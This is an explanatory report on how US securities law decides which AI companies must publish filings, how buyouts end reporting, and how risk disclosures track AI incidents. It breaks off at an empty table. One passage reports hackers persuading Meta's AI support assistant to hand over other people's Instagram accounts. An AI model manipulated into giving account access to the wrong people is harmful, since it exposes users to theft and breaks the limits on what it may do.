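# Private ownership and the public visibility of companies that run critical AI systems

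## How companies enter and leave public reporting

In the United States, a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish regular reports on its business, finances and risks, and investors can sue over false statements in them. Most companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange have no such duty. Congress made these rules in the 1930s to protect investors, but other people also use the reports, which are free to read in EDGAR, the online database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. When a company that runs an important AI system keeps its shares off the exchange, or a buyer removes them, hospitals, schools, journalists and safety regulators go without a source of information they may have come to rely on.

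The leading AI developers now include both public and private companies. SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion from the public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, the largest first sale of shares in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share sale in 2026, citing safety among other things, in an interview summarised in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to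 First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). All three train general-purpose AI models, but securities law requires them to publish different information because they raised their money in different ways.

An AI operator is a company that provides or runs an AI system on which health, safety, money or public services depend. Both OpenAI and a small vendor of hospital software can be AI operators. A listed company has shares that trade on a stock exchange. Any other company is private, whether it is owned by its founders, a parent company or a private equity fund, which pools money from large investors to buy, run and resell companies. A reporting company must file regular public reports with the SEC. Every company with shares on a US exchange is a reporting company, but so are some private companies, for instance because they once sold bonds to the public. Much of what goes into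 the reports depends on whether a fact is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a security. A software fault that injures a few patients can be immaterial if it is too small to affect the company's value.

### Three routes into reporting

The most familiar way for a company to enter public reporting is to list its securities on an exchange. Brokers may not trade a security on an exchange unless the company has registered it under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. *Delisting in the United States* (Gelter and Thel, 2024) explains that Congress made registration a condition of trading on an exchange rather than ordering companies to register, presumably because it doubted how far federal power reached. A company that registers must file annual and quarterly reports, and further reports within days of certain events. It must also follow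 federal rules when it asks shareholders for their votes, and its directors, officers and largest shareholders must disclose their own trades in its shares.

A company can also become subject to reporting requirements by selling securities to the public without listing them. The Securities Act of 1933 requires it to register the offering first, and since 1936 section 15(d) of the Exchange Act has required regular reports afterwards. These requirements apply to bonds as well as shares, so a company with a single owner may still have to report. Section 15(d) alone does not subject the company to the rules on shareholder votes and insiders' trades.

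Congress added the holder-count rule, section 12(g), in 1964 to catch large companies whose shares changed hands outside the exchanges. The current thresholds appear in the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024). A company must register if it has more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares with either

- 2,000 or more holders of record, or
- 500 or more holders of record who are not accredited investors.

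An accredited investor is, roughly, an institution or a person whose wealth, income or professional qualification meets an SEC standard. The company counts its holders on the last day of its financial year and then has 120 days to register, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Banks face only the 2,000-holder test. Companies may exclude people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan in an offering exempt from registration, which can remove many people from the count at a technology company that pays its staff partly in shares.

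Smaller and newer reporting companies already file less than others, and the SEC has proposed extending lighter reporting requirements to companies with less than $2 billion of shares in public hands. The SEC estimates that 81 per cent of current public companies would qualify (cited in WilmerHale, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX are far too large to benefit, but a mid-sized AI operator could stay listed and publish less than it does today.

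### How a company raises billions without reporting

A company avoids the listing route by not listing, and the offering route by selling its securities in private placements, which are sales to selected investors, mostly institutions and wealthy individuals, under exemptions from registration. The exemption that large companies commonly use has no limit on the amount raised. The remaining route depends on a company's assets and its number of holders. Any major company meets the $10 million asset threshold (OpenAI, with revenue of $2 billion a month, takes in that much in under four hours), so whether it must register by this route depends on how many holders it has.

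In 2012, the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act (JOBS Act) raised the limit from 500 holders of record of any kind to 2,000, but kept a limit of 500 for holders who are not accredited investors. A company with 1,500 accredited holders and 400 others would have had to register under the old rule but does not have to now.

The term "holder of record" matters at least as much as the number. It means the person or entity named in the company's register of shareholders, who is often not the one whose money is at risk. A special purpose vehicle, for example, is a shell entity set up for a single investment. If 1,000 people put money into the vehicle and it buys shares in an AI developer, the developer's register gains one name. Gelter and Thel point out that an SEC rule addresses forms of holding meant to evade registration but does not cover the ordinary practice of holding shares in a broker's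 name.

Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, argues in *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, May 2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic benefited from these vehicles for years because they brought in billions while keeping the official count of record holders low. She was responding to announcements both companies made on 11 May 2026. OpenAI warned that unauthorised transfers of its shares, including transfers through such vehicles, might be invalid, and Anthropic declared void any transfers its board had not approved. Alon-Beck interprets this as a clean-up before the companies sold shares to the public. She is plainly right about how the vehicles affect the count, but her claim about the companies' motives is harder to establish. She gives no number of record holders for either company, and both companies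 say they never approved the deals they disowned. A company can also prefer a short list of shareholders for other reasons, such as keeping control over who owns it.

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a funding round with $122 billion in committed capital, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new money. It had announced $110 billion in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. However, $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round still came to $87 billion, which is in the range of the two record share sales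 to the public later that year.

Those three investors count as three holders of record, or a few more if they invest through subsidiaries. OpenAI named 28 investors in all, including managers such as Fidelity, BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, which invest other people's savings. If each of the 28 had used a dozen separate funds, the round would have added 336 holders of record. Many thousands of people can have savings in those funds without being counted as holders.

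OpenAI raised over $3 billion from individual investors through banks, which The Next Web put at less than 2.5 per cent of the round. Unless these investors put in more than about $1.5 million each on average, there were more than 2,000 of them, enough to reach the reporting threshold on their own if each were listed in the shareholder register. Banks commonly pool such clients in a single investment vehicle, which would keep the number of registered holders low. They may have done so here, but OpenAI did not describe the legal form of the holdings in its announcement. OpenAI also announced that several exchange-traded funds, whose shares anyone can buy, would hold a stake in it. Members of the public can therefore have money in OpenAI even though it is not required to report to them.

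Private funding has limits, even for OpenAI. EconoTimes reported that the company had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investor interest fell short of expectations, and had not yet completed the round. A company that needs more money than private investors will supply has a strong reason to go public, even if it dislikes the reporting requirements.

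### How a company leaves

The number of listed companies in the United States has fallen from about 7,000 in 1996 to slightly under 4,000. Gelter and Thel think this decline most likely has a mix of economic causes. A company can leave the exchange through a buyout, in which all of its shares are purchased. Delisting removes the shares from the exchange, while deregistration is a separate step that ends their registration with the SEC. A buyout normally involves both.

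A buyout that takes a public company private begins with a merger agreement. The buyer usually sets up a subsidiary that merges into the target, so that the target survives with one owner and its former shareholders receive cash. The target must announce the signing on Form 8-K, the report for significant events, generally within four business days. It must also make the agreement public.

A buyout then requires a going-private statement, Schedule 13E-3, if the company itself or an affiliate, such as a controlling shareholder, is on the buying side. The statement must give the purpose of the deal, the source of the money, the plans for the company afterwards and the insiders' reasons for considering the deal fair. False statements can bring penalties. Revlon, the cosmetics company, paid $850,000 in 2013 to settle SEC charges that it had kept an adviser's unfavourable opinion from its minority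 shareholders and independent directors. When an outside private equity fund buys a company without insiders on its side, the statement is not required, so the public does not get this account of motives and plans. The SEC cannot use the schedule to stop an unfair deal. It proposed a rule in the 1970s that would have allowed this but never adopted it, amid doubts about its legal authority.

The merger then goes to a shareholder vote. In Delaware, where half of all listed US corporations have their legal home, it normally needs a majority of all outstanding shares. A buyer can avoid the vote by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders and completing the merger once it holds enough of them. A parent company that already owns 90 per cent of the shares doesn't need a vote either. When the buyer is a controlling shareholder, Delaware courts have deferred to deals approved by both an independent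 committee and a majority of the other shareholders. These safeguards concern the price and the fairness of the bargaining. Customers and patients have no vote, and shareholders vote on the merger, not on the end of reporting. Shareholders who are about to exchange their shares for cash have little reason to care what the company will publish next year.

After a merger closes, the exchange commonly files Form 25 with the SEC to delist the shares. A company that delists on its own initiative must first give the exchange at least ten days' notice and publish its reasons. Delisting takes effect ten days after the filing unless the SEC intervenes, which it reportedly does only rarely. Until 2006, the SEC had to issue an order before a company could delist.

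Delisting ends only the reporting duty that came from the listing. Duties from the holder-count rule and from past public offerings are suspended while a company is listed and resume when it leaves the exchange. The company can end them by filing Form 15 once Form 25 has taken effect. The main condition is fewer than 300 holders of record, or fewer than 500 if the company's assets are small. After a full buyout, the company has one shareholder, so its shares meet this condition.

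| Duty | When it stops |
|---|---|
| Annual, quarterly and event reports that the company owes because of its listing | When delisting takes effect, ten days after Form 25 |
| The same reports, where the company owes them under the holder-count rule or because of a past public offering | At once, on the filing of Form 15 |
| Federal rules on shareholder votes and on disclosure of insiders' trades | When registration ends: 90 days after Form 25 for the listing, normally 90 days after Form 15 for the holder-count rule |

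Outside readers learn little during the 90 days, because a company with a single owner has no scattered shareholders whose votes it must seek and no insiders trading in its shares. The reports that outsiders read can stop less than two weeks after the sale closes. If a sale closes on 1 February and Form 25 is filed that day, the company can file Form 15 around 11 February. It then need not file the annual report due in March, even though that report would have covered a year in which the company was listed throughout. If the company withdraws Form 15 or the SEC denies it, the company has 60 days to file every report it missed.

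Public debt can keep a company reporting after a buyout. If the company's bonds trade on an exchange, it has to delist them as well as its shares before it can stop. If it sold bonds in a registered offering and they remain outstanding, section 15(d) requires it to report as long as the bonds have 300 or more holders of record, and in any case for the financial year in which the registration took effect. Most bonds, like most shares, are held in the names of banks and brokers, so an issue with thousands of investors can have fewer than 300 holders of record. Some bond contracts require the company to keep supplying reports even when the law does not, but they may allow it to send them only to bondholders. Debt raised to pay for a buyout rarely creates a duty to report publicly, because buyers tend to borrow from banks and private lenders or sell bonds in private placements. Whether a particular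 AI operator will keep reporting after a buyout therefore depends on its outstanding bonds and their terms as well as its shares.

A company can also stop reporting while members of the public still own its shares, which lawyers call going dark. It might buy back shares from small holders, or merge many shares into one so that small holders end up with fractions and take cash, until fewer than 300 names remain in the register. Since one broker's name can cover thousands of customers, the true number of owners may be far higher. The shares still trade outside the exchanges, often with little information available about the company. The studies that Gelter and Thel review found that share prices tended to fall when companies went dark. Even so, stopping is harder than never starting. A company that once sold shares to the public and has 1,000 holders of record must keep reporting after it delists,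 while one that raised all its money privately from 1,000 accredited investors never had to begin.

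## Comparing the disclosure duties of listed and private companies

Suppose a listed American company sells hospitals software that reads scans, and it has no publicly held bonds. A private equity fund then buys all $1 billion of its publicly traded shares. The software and the patients stay the same, but every duty to the SEC in the table below ends.

| Matter | Trigger when listed | Deadline when listed | Who is liable for a false statement | What the company must publish when private |
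|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business description | End of the financial year | Form 10-K, 60 days after year-end | The company, and the officers and directors who sign | Nothing |
| Accounts | End of the year (audited) and of each of the first three quarters (unaudited) | 60 days after year-end, 40 days after quarter-end | The same people, and the auditor for its own opinion | Nothing |
| Risk factors | End of the year, with material changes each quarter | With Forms 10-K and 10-Q | The company and those who sign | Nothing, though buyers of its securities may receive some privately |
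| Lawsuits and investigations | A material case is pending, or the company knows that a government body is contemplating one | With Forms 10-K and 10-Q | The company and those who sign | Nothing, though court files are usually open |
| Cybersecurity governance | End of the year | With Form 10-K | The company and those who sign | Nothing |
| Serious cyber incident | The company decides that the incident is material | Form 8-K, four business days after that decision | The company, and officers responsible for the statement | Nothing to the SEC, though state law may require data breach notices |
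| Departure of a director, top executive or auditor | Resignation, dismissal or notice of it | Form 8-K, four business days | The company, and officers responsible for the statement | Nothing at the time |
| Major contract | Signing of a material contract outside the ordinary course of business | Form 8-K, four business days | The company, and officers responsible for the statement | Nothing, though a public customer may publish it |
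| Executive pay | End of the year | Usually in the proxy statement for the shareholders' meeting, within 120 days of year-end | The company and its directors | Nothing |

Companies with at least $700 million of shares held by the public have 60 days to file their annual report, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Companies below that level have 75 days, and most of those below $75 million have 90.

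### What goes into the reports

Regulation S-K, an SEC rulebook from the early 1980s, governs the narrative parts of US securities filings (Securities Law Blog, *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K*). Under it, the scan-reading company must describe its products, its markets and the government rules that affect it, where these are material to understanding the business. It can describe its best-selling product at length and omit one that earns little, even if several intensive care units rely on that product. Companies vary considerably in how much they disclose about AI in these passages.

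An outside auditor must check the annual accounts. At most companies with more than $75 million of shares in public hands, the auditor must also give an opinion on financial controls, the checks that keep the books accurate. The auditor does not test whether the software reads scans correctly, but the accounts can still help a hospital by showing whether a supplier is running out of cash and how much it spends on research and development.

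The item on lawsuits allows a company to omit routine litigation and any damages claim worth up to 10 per cent of its current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year). The item generally does not cover an investigation until officials are contemplating a case. Accounting rules may require a note earlier if a material loss is reasonably possible. Many companies also disclose investigations before they have to, partly because leaving them out could make something else in the report misleading.

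Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a listed company to describe each year how it identifies and manages material cybersecurity risks, which managers are responsible for them and how the board oversees them. The regulation has no equivalent item for AI, so a company need not describe who approves a new model for release or who can withdraw a faulty one, unless that information is material under another item.

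Besides announcing unusual contracts on Form 8-K, a listed company must file as an exhibit any ordinary contract on which its business substantially depends. If the scan-reading software runs on a model rented from a single AI developer, the contract with that developer may well have to be filed. The company can black out terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential, which often include prices.

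A listed company must report the departure of a director, its chief executive, its finance or operating chief, or any other executive whose pay it disclosed by name, but it need not explain why an executive left. It need not report the departure of a head of AI safety who is outside that group. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it and file any letter the director has written about it. When an auditor leaves, the company must report recent disagreements over the accounts and file a letter in which the auditor confirms or disputes what the company reported.

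A listed company's proxy statement normally explains how the company sets bonuses for its five or so named officers, so readers can see whether those bonuses depend only on sales or also on safety-related measures such as reliability.

### Serious cyber incidents

Since December 2023 listed companies have had to report a material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* describes this requirement as part of the same package that created the annual governance disclosure. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. A company that discovered an intrusion on 1 March 2026 and judged it material on Friday 20 March had until Thursday 26 March to file. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if publication would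 pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

The report must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects on the company. It need not include technical details that would hamper the response. If some facts are still unknown, the company must add them later in an amendment. SEC rules protect a company from fraud suits over the mere failure to file this item on time, but not over a false statement in it.

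Companies rarely file under Item 1.05. In the two years after the SEC clarified the item's scope in 2024, 29 companies did so, while 50 disclosed incidents through a voluntary part of the form, according to a law firm's count in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. Those 29 are less than 1% of US listed companies.

Many AI failures would not count as cyber incidents under the rule. It defines a cyber incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. An attacker's tampering with the scan-reading model fits this definition, but an update after which the model misses tumours does not, because the company authorised it. If such a failure threatens the company's finances, it may appear in the quarterly report, but no item of Form 8-K specifically covers it.

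### Who answers for a false report

The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify every annual and quarterly report, and face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify one they know to be false. The SEC can act against the company for a false report without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Investors who sue for fraud, by contrast, must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that they relied on the statement or the market price when they bought or sold shares, and that the falsehood cost them money.

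A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter standard. It is liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest, though its directors, its auditor and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care. Companies that raise money frequently commonly incorporate their annual and quarterly reports into their registration statements, so the same standard applies to those reports.

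Hospitals and patients cannot bring these claims unless they own the company's shares. They benefit from the liability only because it makes the company and its lawyers careful about what they publish for investors.

### What still binds a private company

The main federal ban on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to private companies too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million from investors while telling them that AI completed the app's purchases, when contract workers were doing it by hand. Consumer protection law also forbids deceptive claims to customers, whether the company is listed or private.

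These laws punish false statements but do not require anyone to make statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A private company can therefore lower its legal risk by publishing less, while a listed company can do so only where no disclosure item requires the information.

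A company that raises money through a private placement usually files Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form is published on EDGAR and lists the directors and executive officers, the amount sought and sold, and the number of investors. It contains no financial statements and almost nothing about the product, and the company may decline to give even a revenue range. Some companies avoid the form by relying directly on the statutory exemption rather than on the SEC rule that requires the filing. After a buyout, the new owner may put in money without an offering that requires the form.

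State filings add little. A Delaware corporation must report the names of its directors and one officer each year, but not its shareholders or its accounts. Its certificate of incorporation is also public. At a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI's operating company, the certificate sets out the public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. The corporation must also report on that benefit to its shareholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to share the report with anyone else unless its own documents require it.

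Private companies produce much of the information that listed companies publish. Lenders normally require accounts, and a company that pays its staff more than $10 million in shares within 12 months under the usual exemption from registration must give those employees financial statements and a description of the risks. A customer such as a hospital has to obtain the same documents by contract.

### AI operators inside listed parents

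Waymo, the robotaxi company, belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent. Waymo does not file its own reports, and Alphabet has to report only what is material to its own investors. Alphabet includes Waymo's results in a segment called Other Bets, alongside unrelated ventures. In 2024 the segment had revenue of $1.6 billion, less than half a per cent of Alphabet's $350 billion.

The threshold for disclosing lawsuits is based on the whole group's current assets, so a listed parent can leave out large claims against a subsidiary. Alphabet had about $164 billion of current assets at the end of 2024, so a damages claim against Waymo could reach $16 billion before Alphabet had to disclose it under the item on legal proceedings. The accounting rules might require a note at a lower figure, but they also apply to Alphabet's accounts as a whole. For the same reason, Alphabet might not have to report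 on Form 8-K a cyber incident at Waymo that would be a disaster for an independent robotaxi company.

Parent companies differ in how much they disclose about their subsidiaries. General Motors reported its robotaxi unit, Cruise, as a separate segment, which let outsiders follow Cruise's losses. A parent must generally report a business separately once it reaches about a tenth of the group's revenue, profit or assets. Below that threshold, the parent has some choice.

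The public can lose as much information about a company when a listed company buys it as when a private equity fund does. Nuance, whose speech software doctors use to write clinical notes, published its own annual reports until Microsoft bought it in 2022. Its results then became a small part of the accounts of Microsoft, which had revenue of nearly $200 billion a year. Someone reviewing a purchase should compare the AI operator's size with the buyer's before relying on the buyer's stock market listing to keep the operator visible to the public.

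### Company accounts in Britain and the EU

In Britain nearly every limited company must file accounts at Companies House, the public register, whether or not its shares are publicly traded. Private companies must file within nine months of their year-end, and public limited companies within six. Larger companies need an audit and must include a strategic report that describes their principal risks. Small companies can leave out the profit and loss account and usually don't need an audit. A company currently counts as small if it meets two of three limits: turnover of £15 million, assets of £7.5 million and 50 employees. Many AI start-ups fall within these limits.

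The register also shows who runs and controls a company. The company must report a change of director within 14 days and name people who hold more than a quarter of its shares or votes. Directors commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly approve accounts that break the rules. However, they are liable by statute only to the company for false statements in the strategic report, so a customer who relied on the report cannot sue them under that statute.

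This system can reveal more about a foreign-owned subsidiary than its parent discloses. DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, filed accounts for 2020 that showed turnover of £826 million and a profit of £44 million, which Alphabet did not give in its American filings. The turnover came from work for other Alphabet companies, at prices set within the group, so it is weak evidence of what the laboratory's products earned. The accounts still gave outsiders a sense of the operation's scale.

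EU law likewise requires limited companies to publish annual accounts, normally within 12 months of the year-end. Medium-sized and large companies must have their accounts audited, and large ones must also describe their principal risks. Member states can relax the rules for smaller companies, and France lets the smallest keep their accounts confidential. Neither Britain nor the EU requires private companies to file anything like the full list of American event reports. A hospital in Leeds can check whether its private supplier was solvent last year, which a hospital in Ohio often cannot do, but company law does not require the supplier to disclose a cyberattack that happened last week.

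### The SEC's plans to shrink the listed side

In 2026 the SEC proposed three cuts to what listed companies must report, but it had adopted none of them by late November. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), published by the law firm on 18 November, advised companies to keep following the existing pay disclosure rules. The half-yearly reporting plan was still a proposal on 24 November.

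In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, the SEC's chair argues for a general cut in disclosure requirements (Atkins, 2026). He points to the shrinking number of public companies and says that years of added rules have made reports so long that investors ignore them. He considers information material only if it helps an investor evaluate financial returns, and expects market forces to bring out anything else investors want. That may work for investors, who can sell their shares or press management, but it offers less to a school that depends on the company's software and owns none of its shares.

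The SEC's proposal of 5 May would let any company replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S. Each company would make this choice every year by ticking a box on its annual report. Form 10-S would require the same kinds of information as a quarterly report, including accounts that an auditor has reviewed but not audited. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) cites a 2019 Nasdaq survey in which companies' compliance costs averaged $334,698 a quarter. At that rate, filing two fewer reports a year would save about $670,000, which is trivial for Anthropic but significant for a small software vendor.

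If a regulator sued the scan-reading company on 1 September, the company's next quarterly report would be due by 9 November. Under the proposal, its next regular report could be the annual one, due around 1 March. The SEC observes that quarterly reports may give the market little new information when companies also announce their earnings separately, and it expects many to keep doing so. But earnings announcements are mostly about money. Updates on lawsuits and new risks appear in the quarterly report itself, so readers interested in safety have more to lose than the SEC's argument suggests.

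Evidence from abroad partly supports both sides. The EU ended compulsory quarterly reporting in 2013 and Britain in 2014. Studies summarised by Gibson Dunn found that most British companies kept reporting quarterly and that ending the requirement had no statistically significant effect on long-term investment, which weakens one of the main arguments for ending it. Companies that stopped lost analyst coverage, and their shares became harder to trade.

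Investor groups have objected strongly to the SEC's semi-annual reporting proposal. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned of wider information gaps and higher costs, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) puts the number of public comments above 200,000, with 99 per cent opposed. Because the campaign recruited commenters, that figure reflects its organising more than public opinion. The more substantial criticism comes from scholars at the Wharton business school, who conclude in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

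**Lighter duties for more companies.** On 19 May the SEC proposed raising the threshold for full reporting from $700 million to $2 billion. The scan-reading company, at $1 billion, would drop to the lighter tier. It would have 90 days instead of 60 to file its annual report, and could leave risk factors out of its annual and quarterly reports. It would no longer need an auditor's opinion on its financial controls, and would disclose the pay of three executives instead of five. A later buyout would remove less information from public view, because the company would already have stopped publishing some of it.

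Under the proposal, the full duties cannot apply to a company until it has reported for 60 consecutive months, whatever its size. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, so they could use the lighter tier until about the end of 2031, although they are too large to stay in it after that. Under the present rules, a company of their size moves into the top tier after roughly a year. Two of the largest AI developers could therefore stop publishing risk factors in their annual reports while their systems are changing very fast.

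Companies might still choose to keep their risk factors up to date. Ropes & Gray point out that a company without current risk factors would need longer to prepare a new sale of securities, because the offering documents must still include them. AI developers that expect to raise money therefore often have good reason to keep the text current, while a profitable vendor that doesn't need new capital has less reason to do so.

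Although most public companies would fall into the lighter tier, the SEC estimates that they account for only 6.5 per cent of the value of shares in public hands. It made that estimate before SpaceX and Anthropic listed, and their shares would now raise that percentage. Weighing companies by the money invested in them suits the SEC's purpose, but that measure bears little relation to how many patients or pupils depend on a company. The change could come quickly. Faegre Drinker's *SEC Proposes Dramatic Changes to Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that if the rules took effect during 2027, companies could reassess their status and use the lighter duties that same year.

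The SEC's proposal of 13 November would require companies to disclose the pay of only two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of typically five or more. It would also raise the reporting threshold for perks from $10,000 to $150,000. The SEC (2026) reasoned that these two people manage the most consequential matters and that their pay is generally the most material to investors. At an AI developer, a chief scientist may be as consequential as the finance chief. The change might also affect reports of departures, because Form 8-K currently covers the departure of any executive whose pay the company discloses by name. Unless the final rule keeps the wider group for these reports, a chief technology officer could leave without a filing. Morrison Foerster expects that if the SEC adopts the rule in 2027, most companies could start following it in 2028 and would have to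 by 2029.

Atkins has also discussed letting companies omit immaterial information from any item of Regulation S-K, perhaps with an exception for pay. Many items currently require disclosure whether or not the information is material. A separate SEC (2026) proposal would rescind the rule that lets shareholders put proposals on the ballot at company meetings.

### The petition against the cyber incident rule

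Five banking and securities trade groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. In April 2026 they asked it to repeal or sharply narrow both that item and the annual disclosure of cybersecurity governance (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The SEC had not acted on the petition by June 2026, so the item remained in force. At least two commissioners are sympathetic to the petitioners. Hester Peirce voted against the rule in 2023, and Mark Uyeda wants a simpler governance item to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices" (BCLP, *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*). For a hospital that relies on the company, pressure to improve weak practices would be a reason to keep the governance item.

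The trade groups argue that a public filing shows attackers that a company is vulnerable, and that attackers can use AI to watch filings and probe the companies named in them. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replies in the American Banker article that the filing need not reveal which weakness the attackers used. The article also cites assessments from 2024 and January 2025 that found AI had not transformed hacking, but these are too old to establish what attackers can do with current models. Erez Liebermann, a lawyer whose firm helped to prepare a separate letter urging repeal, says that attackers have cited the rule in ransom negotiations and that a filing confirms to them that the damage is material. One gang reported its victim to the SEC to press for payment.

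The banks also say that the government would lose nothing, because they already report incidents to their regulators in confidence. That argument holds only for companies that have such a regulator. A company that sells AI tutoring software to schools may have no federal regulator to notify. If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, an attack on that company that exposed no personal data could go unreported to the public even while its shares were listed.

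## Sorting company filings for information about AI safety

An annual report can run to well over a hundred pages, most of them about money. A reader who cares about safety can get through it faster by asking what each passage would help someone decide. A passage is useful for safety if it would help a hospital, school or regulator decide whether to keep using an AI system, restrict it or ask the company a specific question. It is indirectly useful if it concerns the company's means or motives for running the system well, such as its cash or its dependence on one supplier. It is empty if it contains only what is already obvious about any company in the same business.

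The annual report of a company that sells scan-reading software might include three sentences about its AI. "In March we withdrew version 4 of our chest product after it missed tumours at two hospitals" is useful for safety. "We rent the model behind all our products from one developer, which can cancel on 90 days' notice" is indirectly useful. "Our AI may produce inaccurate results, which could damage our reputation" contains no useful information about safety.

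A reader can test a doubtful sentence by replacing the company's name with a competitor's. If the sentence is still true, it is probably uninformative. It also helps to check whether the company writes that something "may" happen or that it has happened. Companies have a legal reason to get this right. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million and Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that they had described a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred. A federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on similar grounds. Other courts take a narrower view, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without resolving the question.

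A change of tense between two company reports can be worth following up. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that began on 17 April 2026, in which hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to hand over other people's Instagram accounts. In January, Meta had warned that its AI projects "may introduce" new vulnerabilities. In its quarterly report of 30 April, it wrote that they "have introduced" them, and added a reference to AI agents. The passage did not mention the stolen accounts, and Meta may have changed it for other reasons, but a reader who compared the two reports could have asked the company why.

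### How often companies mention AI risk

Until recently, few companies mentioned AI risks in their filings. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 per cent in the reports for 2020 to 43 per cent in those for 2024. Most of the increase came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024, about a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so many of the new warnings came from companies that do not depend heavily on AI.

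Companies averaged only 2.7 different sentences about AI risk in their 2024 filings. Two of the researchers read 444 such sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology companies. Legal and competitive risks took up the most space. When companies wrote about dangers to people, they mainly described criminals using AI for cyberattacks or fraud, and leaks of private data. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities of AI models or job losses caused by AI. The largest technology companies tended to attribute problems to third parties who misuse their models or supply faulty data, and seldom to their own development work.

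Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe much of this text as vague or boilerplate, a judgement based on their reading of 50 companies' filings rather than on systematic measurement. The increase from 4 to 43 per cent is based on the whole set. In one of their better examples, an infrastructure fund managed by Blackstone admitted that neither it nor the businesses it invests in could fully check how an AI system reaches its results, though this is true of nearly everyone who uses a modern AI system.

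More frequent warnings about AI could mean that companies are telling investors about real dangers, or only that lawyers now expect to see AI among the listed risks. Comparing the warnings with what later went wrong can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues made this comparison for incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They combined three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and an OECD monitor. After merging duplicates and removing events in which nobody had yet come to harm, they had 9,001 AI incidents. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. The filings were annual, quarterly and event-specific reports, including the versions that foreign companies file.

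Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labelled each incident with the kind of harm, the victims and the organisations that had supplied or used the system. The kinds of harm came from a list of 24 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines many earlier lists. The model had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller model labelled a tenth of the incidents again, and a person labelled 100 of them. The person and the main model agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

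The researchers labelled the filings the same way. They found 7,495 passages about AI in the risk factors of annual and quarterly reports. Of these passages, 2,367 named a type of harm from the list. The rest, more than two thirds, were about something else, such as competition, or were too vague to classify.

For each incident, they checked whether the company's risk factors already named that type of harm when the incident began. They then checked whether the next annual or quarterly report named it, or whether the company had reported the incident itself. The two checks gave four possible outcomes.

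| Outcome | Named the type of harm before? | Named it afterwards? | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
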